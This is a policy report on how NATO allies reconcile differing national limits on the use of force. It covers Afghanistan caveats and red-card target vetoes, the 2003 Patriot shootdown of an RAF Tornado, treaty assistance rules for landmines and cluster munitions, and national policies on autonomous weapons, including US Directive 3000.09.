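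| Presidential, single-party or minority | Romania, Spain | Australia | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Canada, France |

The pattern holds but is weaker than it looks. According to the study itself, Turkey's coalition government ended in 2002, before NATO took over the mission, while Australia had a coalition until 2007. If those two countries switched rows, each row would have three countries with tight caveats, but loose caveats would still be much more common in the second row.

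The three case studies are more convincing, because they trace who made each decision. In 2002 Canadian commanders essentially had to call Ottawa whenever their battle group left its base, and in 2004 an answer could take 24 hours or more. Rick Hillier, a Canadian general who commanded the whole NATO force that year, could not overrule the colonel in charge of Canada's contingent without calling Ottawa. He nicknamed the Canadian battalions "CAN'T BATs". Hillier became head of the Canadian military in 2005 and loosened the rules. Brigadier General David Fraser, who led Canadian troops in heavy fighting in 2006, said, "Everything I did over there was notification, not approval."

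Saideman and Auerswald attribute the change to experience. Hillier's predecessor, Ray Henault, remembered that Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death in Somalia, and he wanted to control the troops' behaviour. Hillier remembered being frustrated by tight restrictions in the Balkans and cared more about results. This explanation fits the interviews, but the change would have been hard to predict, since Hillier and several of his staff had also lived through the Somalia affair and drawn a different lesson from it.

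Germany changed much less. The German parliament, the Bundestag, had to approve the mission every year, and ministers wrote restrictions they thought its members would accept. German troops stayed largely in the north. When Afghan battalions with German mentors moved to fight elsewhere, the mentors stayed behind. In 2009, as violence spread north, the defence minister allowed some offensive operations, apparently without telling the parliamentary defence committee, whose members were surprised to learn of it in July.

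The French president could decide alone. Jacques Chirac kept the regular French troops in and around Kabul, where there was little fighting, while a small special forces unit fought in the south. Nicolas Sarkozy, who wanted more influence in NATO, moved a battalion to a more dangerous province. French mentors could accompany their Afghan battalion anywhere, but only with permission from Paris. According to several Canadian officers, the need for permission made one French team about 24 hours late for an important operation after a prison break in 2008.

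Public opinion explains the differences in caveats poorly. Average support for the mission was 21 percent in Poland and 38 percent in Germany, yet Polish troops had loose caveats and German troops tight ones. The threat of terrorism also explains them poorly, because Spain kept tight caveats even though an attack had killed 191 people there in 2004. The pair later conducted more than 250 interviews for a 2014 book and reached the same main conclusion about coalition governments, according to Carleton University's *NATO in Afghanistan*.

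Written caveats are only one way for a government to control its troops. Saideman's lecture slides, published in 2014 by CIPS, a University of Ottawa research centre, also list choosing commanders who share the government's preferences, monitoring them, and using promotion to reward or punish them. An officer who expects punishment at home may therefore refuse a mission that no caveat forbids.

### How a red card stops a strike

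NATO's procedures allow for national limits from the start. Under the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the North Atlantic Council approves an operation's rules of engagement, the broad sets of targets commanders may attack, and the level of collateral damage they may accept. The Supreme Allied Commander passes these decisions down as guidance. The doctrine's previous edition, *AJP-3.9* (2016), allows the guidance to be stricter than international law but never looser.

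Governments then add their own limits, ideally while the operation is still in planning. These limits come from policy or from law, including treaties. A government tells NATO which targets its forces may not attack, which ones need national approval, who gives that approval and how to get it. It can also modify the rules of engagement for its own troops. Germany attached "Special Remarks" to NATO's rules for Afghanistan, allowing German troops to use lethal force only against an attack under way or imminent.

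During the operation, headquarters staff check that a target is lawful, fits the rules and rests on credible intelligence. The commander approves a list and assigns each target to a force that can strike it. A red card holder can then intervene. Jacobsen and Andersen (2019), in *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, explain that a central American headquarters assigns targets to the coalition's jets, but a jet may strike only after its own country's red card team approves. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University project, the team considers whether its government's mandate and the law allow the strike, whether it wants to carry out the strike, and whether the available weapons can do so acceptably.

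A country's red card holder can approve a target, refuse it, or refer it to the capital if it exceeds the holder's authority. A refusal keeps that country's aircraft out of the strike, but the commander may assign the strike to another ally whose rules permit it, or cancel it. NATO removed the term "red card holder" from its targeting doctrine in 2021, but a "national approval authority" can still veto its country's participation.

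Under NATO's targeting doctrine, commanders who doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action are to presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation because it holds that customary law contains no such presumption. It also reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting, because the American definition of "target" is narrower. An American officer and a European one could therefore start from different assumptions about the same doubtful building, even though both are using the same published standard.

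Allies can't always see each other's limits on the use of force. The IIHL, an institute in Italy that teaches humanitarian law, published a handbook on rules of engagement partly because officers on international courses often know only their own country's classified rules, which they may not share with officers from other countries. A red card holder can apply such rules without revealing them by answering only yes or no.

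### The Tornado and the Patriot

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

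As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer used its flight path and other characteristics to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The battery also sent the aircraft an identification signal, which allied aircraft answer with a code through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments did not show. The coalition used a simpler, unencrypted code as a second check, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio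 relay through a neighbouring battery and limited information about nearby air traffic.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and launched. They complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given little attention to recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

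According to the British account, the crew decided to fire. A US Defense Department task force, quoted by MIT Technology Review, described the operating protocol of the American Patriots as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq did not mount attacks on that scale, and the task force credited Patriot with shooting down eight or nine missiles in all. The British and American descriptions are compatible, because people made the final decision but got nearly all their information about the target from the machine. Their training discouraged them from doubting it, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would not have saved the Tornado.

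Britain had a three-star national commander alongside the American commander in Qatar, and a two-star RAF officer at the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. They could refuse to send British aircraft on a mission, but they had no veto, or "red card", over an American battery that was defending itself.

The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who ran operations in that airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits should show every kind of IFF failure. The RAF took steps to install a new IFF system in all its Tornados, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The American task force wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, with changes to its software, displays and training.

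On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, US Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). Both the pilot and the battery were American, so differences between allies' rules cannot explain that failure. According to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence progress in combat identification*, a British parliamentary committee had already made recommendations on combat identification in 2002.

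### When there are only seconds

A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second. A ship that detects one 25 kilometres away has about 25 seconds to identify it, decide and shoot it down. The Canadian officers in Kabul sometimes waited a day to hear from Ottawa. Red card decisions are much faster. The Washington Times (2015) reported that, according to the commander of the air campaign against Islamic State, most approvals for unplanned strikes came within minutes. That is fast enough to hit a parked truck, but too slow to stop the missile before it reaches the ship.

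The Athens promise applied only when time permitted, so it would not cover decisions made too quickly for allies to consult each other. A physical lock works better, because an electronic version of the Thor keys could open in a fraction of a second. But someone must still judge whether a particular target justifies opening the lock at that moment. That judgment takes longer than opening the lock, and a faster key doesn't give the person more time to make it.

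Governments could make the judgment earlier by approving in advance every engagement of a certain type, inside a certain area, for the next six hours. Caveats already work this way, and a network could easily apply some of them if governments wrote them in a form that software could read. For example, "stay in the north" can be stored as a line on a map. Germany's rule about imminent attacks would be much harder to apply, since someone or something still has to decide what counts as imminent.

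Advance approval also requires a default for doubtful cases. Under a red card, a jet may not strike until its national team says yes, so the target is safe if no answer comes. In Kuwait, by contrast, the lack of an IFF reply contributed to the Tornado being treated as a threat. Allies could probably agree that an offensive strike should wait for an answer, but they would find this harder to accept for missile defence, where holding fire might kill the people the system protects. The country that owns the battery and the country whose aircraft fly past it may reasonably want different defaults.

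Most of the causes of the Tornado's loss were in place before the Patriot crew had its minute to decide whether to fire. Broad classification criteria had been chosen, the return route had been planned without allowing for the Patriots' arcs of fire, and a battery had been put on duty without all its codes. Britain could have objected to any of these decisions beforehand, but only if its officers had known about the American weapon's settings and had the right to question them.

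## Landmines and cluster munitions: weapons only some allies ban, 1997 to 2026

National caveats do not settle how far troops may help an ally do something their own government forbids. NATO governments faced this problem after 1997, when most of them, but not the United States, banned antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The problem arose again in 2008 over cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area.

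### What counts as helping

By the mid-1990s, talks on mines under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 countries signed. The Ottawa Convention took effect in March 1999, and by early 2025 every NATO member except the United States had joined.

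Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Article 1(1)(c) also forbids them to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. A strict reading could make it illegal for a Canadian officer to help plan an American operation that included a minefield.

The convention allows no reservations, so several governments instead filed declarations of how they understood it, which appear in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*. Canada declared that "mere participation" in operations with non-members that use mines would not by itself count as assistance. Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic filed similar declarations but also mentioned "planning". Australia went further and defined the convention's verbs one by one:

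| Word | What Australia takes it to mean |
|---|---|
| Use | Physically laying mines, but not benefiting indirectly from mines that someone else laid |
| Assist | Taking a direct physical part in a banned activity, but not indirect support such as guarding the people who do it |
| Encourage | Actually requesting a banned activity |
| Induce | Offering threats or incentives to bring one about |

Many other members read the ban more strictly. Human Rights Watch (2010) listed the acts they agreed were prohibited in joint operations, including providing security for mines, accepting rules of engagement that permit their use, and knowingly gaining a military benefit from them. An Australian platoon could therefore guard American engineers laying a minefield without breaking the convention as Australia understood it, but a platoon from one of the stricter countries could not.

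The gap was narrower in practice. The Monitor, the research arm of the campaigns against both weapons, listed more than 40 members, including Australia, Britain and Canada, that would not help plan or carry out mine use in joint operations. Those three apparently wanted legal protection for soldiers who worked near American mines, with no intention of helping to lay them.

The United States also gave its allies few chances to test these distinctions. A British defence minister told Parliament that between March and early December 1999, British forces had joined seven operations and 36 exercises abroad with non-members, and that none had involved antipersonnel mines (Hansard, 1999).

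### American pressure over cluster munitions

In 2007 Norway and a group of like-minded governments began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, again outside the CCW. The United States did not take part but lobbied its allies. An American paper, quoted in a history by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that NATO could tolerate the Ottawa ban only because allies did not consider antipersonnel mines central to their defence. It called cluster munitions "more mission critical" and warned that if allies accepted a similar ban on assistance, the damage would extend to combined planning, training, procurement and logistics.

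Australia called the issue a national "red line". Military lawyers from Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan argued that the Americans were more likely to use cluster munitions than mines, so allied personnel would risk prosecution unless the treaty expressly permitted joint operations. Norway, also a NATO member, disagreed. Its lawyers pointed out that coalition members already had different legal obligations, since the United States belonged neither to the Ottawa Convention nor to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a major treaty on the conduct of war.

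Norway was right that coalitions could function this way, but individual soldiers still could not be sure whether passing on a request for an air strike might be a crime, and the other allies wanted an answer in the text. *US pressure felt at Dublin cluster munitions conference* (Docherty, 2008) reports that campaigners at the final conference in Dublin in May 2008 called the United States "the elephant not in the room". Disarmament Diplomacy reported that joint operations were almost the last issue negotiators settled.

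### Article 21, clause by clause

The settlement was Article 21, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010). Paragraph 1 obliges members to encourage other states to join. Paragraph 2 requires them to tell non-member allies about their obligations under the convention, promote its norms and make their "best efforts" to discourage those allies from using cluster munitions.

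Paragraph 3 gives the American allies the permission they wanted. Members and their personnel may take part in military cooperation and operations with non-members that might do things the convention bans, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1". Those provisions include a ban on assistance much like Ottawa's.

Paragraph 4 limits the permission. It does not authorize a member:

- to develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions;
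- to stockpile or transfer them itself;
- to use them itself;
- to expressly request their use where the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control".

The last limit is very narrow. If a British officer on the ground asks an American pilot for cluster bombs, and the pilot's headquarters has any say over which bombs to drop, Britain does not have exclusive control, so paragraph 4 arguably does not cover the request.

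Paragraph 4 also omits assistance. Canada argued in 2011 that the paragraph "expressly and fully delineates" what members may not do in joint operations, which would leave them free to assist in other ways. But Ireland had said in 2009 that deliberate assistance would contradict a member's duty to discourage the same act. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) counted at least 17 members and signatories that broadly agreed with Ireland, eight with ambiguous views, and three that disagreed: Australia, Britain and Canada.

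"Notwithstanding" is a strong word in a treaty, and it favours Canada's reading. But that reading leaves paragraph 2 with little force, because a government could urge an ally not to use cluster munitions and then help plan a strike with them. Ireland's reading gives both paragraphs some effect, because troops can serve beside an ally that might use the weapon but cannot deliberately help it do so. Ireland's law also protects people whose help was unintended or only remotely connected to the banned act.

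Australia's defence department said its personnel could help plan an operation that might include a cluster munition attack, or support it with intelligence or logistics. British law gives anyone charged under the ban a defence if they acted in the course of an international military operation. The Dutch government planned to use national caveats where a coalition's rules of engagement permitted the weapon, and to let parliament inspect them in confidence. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiators, resigned in 2011 because he thought his government's draft law would allow Canadians to "aid and abet" the use of cluster bombs.

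Campaigners regard Article 21 as a loophole. Human Rights Watch (2010) argued that an exception for assistance contradicts the convention's purpose of ending the harm from cluster munitions "for all time". Defenders of the article usually reply that without it, important American allies would have stayed out and kept their own stocks. Australia's red line makes this plausible, though nobody can know whether Australia would have refused to join. USCBL-USCMC, an American campaign coalition, counts 23 NATO members that have signed or joined.

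If even a few of those countries would otherwise have refused, the bargain probably reduced the number of cluster munitions in the world, since members must destroy their stocks within eight years. The bargain also made members less willing to criticize their allies. In 2015 a conference of members condemned any use of cluster munitions "by any actor". Australia, Britain, Canada and Lithuania objected that such absolute language conflicted with Article 21, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

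### Stockpiles and shipments

American weapons stored in allied countries raised a similar problem. According to The Monitor, Germany, Japan, Qatar and Britain held that American antipersonnel mines on their territory were outside their national jurisdiction or control. This let them keep the bases and stay in the Ottawa treaty. Thirty-two members, possibly including some of these four, said they banned the stockpiling or transit of foreign mines.

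The word "itself" is important in Article 21, which bars a member from itself stockpiling cluster munitions but does not expressly mention an ally's stocks on the member's soil. In December 2008 the US State Department told Afghanistan that the US interpreted "military cooperation and operations" to include the transit, storage and even use of cluster munitions on a member's territory. An earlier cable, *08STATE126440* (2008), instructed American diplomats to find out what each host government thought and to stress that governments should consult Washington before acting.

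Britain allowed the United States to store cluster bombs on British soil, according to leaked embassy cables reported in Democracy Now!'s *Cables* (2010). Britain had signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008 but did not ratify it until May 2010. After the leak, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2010) demanded strict parliamentary scrutiny of any such permission.

In July 2023 the United States announced that it would give cluster munitions to Ukraine. Neither country had joined the convention, nor had Russia, which was already using the weapon in Ukraine. Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition to cluster munitions but went on arming Ukraine alongside the United States. The convention's duty to discourage use requires only an effort, so their statements may have satisfied it.

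A shipment across a member's territory would be a harder case. The convention defines a transfer as involving both physical movement and a change of ownership and control. A host government could argue that American shells on an American truck are not transferred until they reach Ukraine, because the United States still owns and controls them. A lawyer who followed Ireland's reading would ask instead whether the government had knowingly helped deliver them.

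Ukraine belonged to the Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines, when the Biden administration announced in November and December 2024 that it would send Ukraine these weapons. In July 2025 Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty "does not allow" suspension, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

### Did allied bans change American practice?

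For about 25 years the United States acted much like a member of the Ottawa Convention. It made no antipersonnel mines after 1997, as Just Security reported, and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. Before 2024 it did not transfer banned mines to anyone. Officially, it stayed out of the convention because it still needed mines to defend South Korea.

American policy was much less steady than American practice. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, counted seven statements of landmine policy between 1996 and the end of the Biden administration. The main changes since 2014 were:

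| Year | President | Where US forces could use antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | Only on the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere, if the mines could self-destruct or deactivate |
| 2022 | Biden | Only on the Korean Peninsula |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere, if the mines can self-destruct and deactivate |

The 2014 US landmine policy is the best evidence of allied and humanitarian influence. According to DVIDS's *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014), the Pentagon pledged not to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the Ottawa Convention bans. The pledge uses the treaty's wording on assistance, although the United States did not join the treaty.

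The pledge lasted less than six years before the first Trump administration withdrew it. At the time, the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* included a question about the effect on NATO members bound by the Ottawa Convention, and answered only that the United States expected other countries to abide by their legal obligations. Biden restored the earlier limits, and the second Trump administration removed them again.

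Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the latest rules on mines in a memo of 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). Regional commanders can approve the use of mines in a major conflict or other exceptional circumstances, and must notify the secretary afterwards. Hegseth ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules stay in force until he signs one.

Both Trump policies kept a ban on "persistent" mines, which remain dangerous indefinitely. Under the 2025 rules, every activated mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it. American forces found this limit easier to accept than a total ban because they could still use mines. The allied bans did not stop either reversal. They probably helped make mines politically damaging, but their effect is hard to separate from that of Congress, campaigners and the kinds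 of war the United States fought.

### Five neighbours of Russia leave

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. All five governments cited the danger from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so.

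Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Britain stayed in the Ottawa Convention. According to the UK Defence Journal, a British minister called withdrawal the sovereign right of the countries concerned but promised to work to limit the damage to disarmament norms.

The withdrawal rules gave the five a reason to leave before a war started. A country can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains a member until the war ends. A government that waited for a Russian attack would therefore be too late. This rule keeps members bound during a war, when governments are most tempted to break the ban, but it also encourages a government that fears an attack to leave in peacetime.

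European allies are now split with one another over landmines, as well as with the United States. Germany, an Ottawa member, is stationing a brigade in Lithuania. If Lithuania lays mines in front of German positions, they will protect German soldiers whether or not Germany asked for them. Under the strict reading of assistance, German commanders may not knowingly benefit from the minefield, though Australia's definition would allow it. Germany has filed no declaration on joint operations, and its officers would need to know which reading applies before they planned the defence.

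### If only some allies banned autonomous weapons

Le Poidevin reported in September 2026 that the United States and Russia opposed the rules on autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Any treaty may therefore bind several US allies but not the United States. Coalitions have worked together under partial bans on mines and cluster munitions, so a partial ban on autonomous weapons would not by itself make joint operations impossible. But the earlier bans covered weapons that a commander could leave out of a particular strike, and the United States rarely used antipersonnel mines.

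Autonomy would be harder to leave out. In the three-ally case that opened this report, one country's drone supplies the video and another's munition attacks. Under Australia's approach to cluster munitions, the first country could provide intelligence even if the munition chose its own target, while Ireland's approach would forbid deliberate help. Deliberate help would be hard to identify on a network that passes every sighting to every weapon, because the drone's crew may not know which weapon will use their video. The treaty would have to specify whether sharing such data counts as assistance, or allies would again decide separately.

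Article 21's test of "exclusive control" would work badly for such a network, because software might assign a target to the nearest available weapon without any officer requesting an autonomous one. A workable clause could require members to label their data as unavailable for autonomous attacks, and require the network to enforce the label. Engineers could then test the legal limit as a technical one before an operation, though it would depend on the non-member's cooperation.

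Australia's definition of assistance centres on physical participation, so it also covers less of what an ally does when machines do the physical work. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a truck-mounted US Army mine dispenser laid two minefields without human assistance in tests in Michigan. The dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. An ally could supply the map and the route for such a truck without any of its soldiers going near the minefield.

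Some allies would also have their own weapons to protect. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Norway and others wanted to allow weapons such as Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, whose submunitions use sensors to find armoured vehicles. Negotiators treated the ability to find a target as a safeguard against scattering explosives blindly. A broad ban on autonomous weapons could prohibit the same shell, so Germany would have reason to seek an exemption even if it supported the ban.

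## National rules on autonomous weapons since 2012

No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such, so each ally's own rules determine what its forces may use. The United States was the first country to announce a policy, in November 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Other allies have since adopted their own phrases for the human role, such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human involvement". Just Security notes that people often use such phrases interchangeably, although some describe what a weapon can do and others describe military policy.

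### What Directive 3000.09 requires

People interpreted the American policy, Directive 3000.09, in opposite ways from the start. Within a week of its release, Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it as presuming that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, read it as setting a "basic requirement" that a human be in the loop when the military uses lethal force.

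Gubrud's reading was closer to the text. The US Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop, and neither does the 2023 revision.

Both versions require weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The requirement doesn't specify when anyone must exercise that judgment. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper explaining that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

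Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorizing any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, while the Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy doesn't prohibit such weapons. Both can be right because most of these weapons need special approval. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed developing one.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, went through the revision clause by clause, having led the Pentagon group that drafted the original. The main changes were:

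| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operating conditions |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles from close by | Also weapons elsewhere on a network, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
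| Modified weapons | No specific rule | New review if the algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially |
| Who can request a waiver | Three reviewing officials together | Any one of four officials |

Scharre concludes from the new limits that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits only have to match what the commander and operator intend, so the area could be a single bridge or a whole strait. A weapon that can't finish its task within those limits must stop or request further input from the operator.

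Tests must be realistic and assume an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, they check that the safety features still work. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave when an enemy is trying to fool it. The US Department of Defense now says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Someone must therefore decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable. That decision matters to allies whose aircraft fly nearby, as the British Tornado did in 2003, but the directive gives them no part in it.

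### Senior reviews, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second time.

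Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look at test results, training and the final legal review, and check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail.

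The 2012 process was hard to use. According to Scharre, the directive didn't make clear where to send a request, and nothing in the Pentagon's purchasing process prompted officials to ask whether a weapon needed review. The revision names an office, creates an advisory working group and requires officials to record why a weapon is exempt. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

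Four categories skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The directive's defensive exemptions cover guns like the Phalanx, but only against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. Scharre's examples of these targets include aircraft and vehicles, many of which have people inside. The directive doesn't ban weapons that select people as targets, but such weapons don't qualify for the exemptions.

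The Pentagon's 2012 rules exempted some defensive weapons from senior approval, and people were close enough to these weapons to shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The revised rules let exempt weapons operate at a distance from people. They also let the Pentagon put one on an uncrewed vessel without senior approval, and Scharre noticed that this exemption omits the words "local defense". That leaves room to argue about how far from the vessel the weapon may attack.

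The revision also dropped a rule for drones that lose contact with their operators. The 2012 version exempted a semi-autonomous drone from the reviews only if, after losing contact, it would not attack any target that an operator hadn't already selected. The change probably matters little, because a drone intended to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and needs the reviews anyway. According to Just Security, the Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could continue after losing their signal, but operators had selected the final target groups.

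The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need". The Department of Defense originally stated that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The revision omits that statement, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. The waiver clause doesn't apply to that paragraph or to the design requirement for human judgment.

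The Pentagon can rewrite the directive that binds it, and the White House ordered it to do so in June 2026. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of any change or waiver, and to report annually on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further that same June and approved a draft defence bill that would put the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. This comes close to requiring a person on the loop, which the directive has never done.

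### Britain and the origin of "meaningful human control"

In 2013 British ministers assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. The British campaign group Article 36 asked what that assurance meant. It argued for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls the weapon in a sense but may not know what it will hit.

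The standard was demanding because it referred to individual attacks, which would exclude a weapon that makes a series of attacks after a single human decision. Governments that later used the phrase often left out the reference to individual attacks.

In 2017 British doctrine defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon of the time could do that, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up missiles that find their own targets. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments. Another Lords committee asked for a workable definition in 2023, but the government declined to adopt one.

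The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, promised meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The policy accepted that people might exercise this control by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, its internal rules on AI, which require "appropriate human oversight".

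Britain has told the UN that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). Britain defines these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This makes the promise partly circular, because a munition that chooses all its own targets isn't fully autonomous if the government decides that it has the right human involvement.

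### France and Germany

France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. It would prohibit fully autonomous ones, which it describes as operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. An ethics committee at the French defence ministry explained in 2021 that, unlike a partially autonomous weapon, a fully autonomous one could change its own operating rules beyond the framework that commanders set.

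Few commanders would want a fully autonomous weapon, so France gives up little by renouncing them. Its conditions on partially autonomous weapons matter more, because they cover nearly any autonomous weapon an army might buy. France requires sufficient human control over these weapons, but the Lieber Institute explains that this can include decisions made during programming and when commanders define how the system will operate. The degree and timing of control depend on the system, the circumstances and the mission.

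Germany has promoted the same two-tier approach as France since 2021. The approach would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and regulate the rest. According to the Lieber Institute, Germany's position is stricter than France's. Germany maintains that humans must make life-and-death decisions and retain control at all times. Its military guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal weapons outside meaningful human oversight. Germany also regards meaningful human control as an existing IHL requirement, so a later government could not drop it simply by changing policy.

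Germany accepts that the necessary level of control depends on the weapon and its surroundings, and it counts control built into the weapon's design toward that level. Nobody approves each vehicle that the submunitions of the SMArt 155 artillery shell find and attack, so unless the shell violates German policy, that policy cannot require a person to approve every target.

The European Union bars its European Defence Fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over strikes against humans. Governments can still buy such weapons with their own money. European programmes depend heavily on American cloud services and software, which the Lieber Institute thinks could make it hard for European governments to enforce their own standards.

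### Other allies

The Netherlands shows that a government's wording doesn't reveal how strict its policy is. Dutch government advisers endorsed meaningful human control in 2015, but they thought people could exercise it during the wider targeting process, before anyone launched the weapon. The Lieber Institute groups the Netherlands with several Nordic, Baltic, central and eastern European allies that prefer to judge control in context under existing law.

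Norway joined France, Germany and the Netherlands in proposing a two-tier approach at the UN in 2022. In 2023, Poland, Japan and South Korea joined the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada in proposing draft rules based on existing international humanitarian law. The draft rules set no fixed point for human approval. Japan has declared that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

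The Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person or the weapon chose a target. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. According to Just Security, the drone's manufacturer, STM, disputed this and said that a human operator was meant to perform its precision strikes.

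In March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Under the policy, an "Accountable Officer" answers for each AI system at its current stage, and officials must document the handover when that responsibility passes to someone else. The officer also ensures that the system has a suitable "control model", with examples ranging from a person in the loop to machines that team up with other machines. The policy does not list any prohibited weapons or specify a point at which a person must approve a strike.

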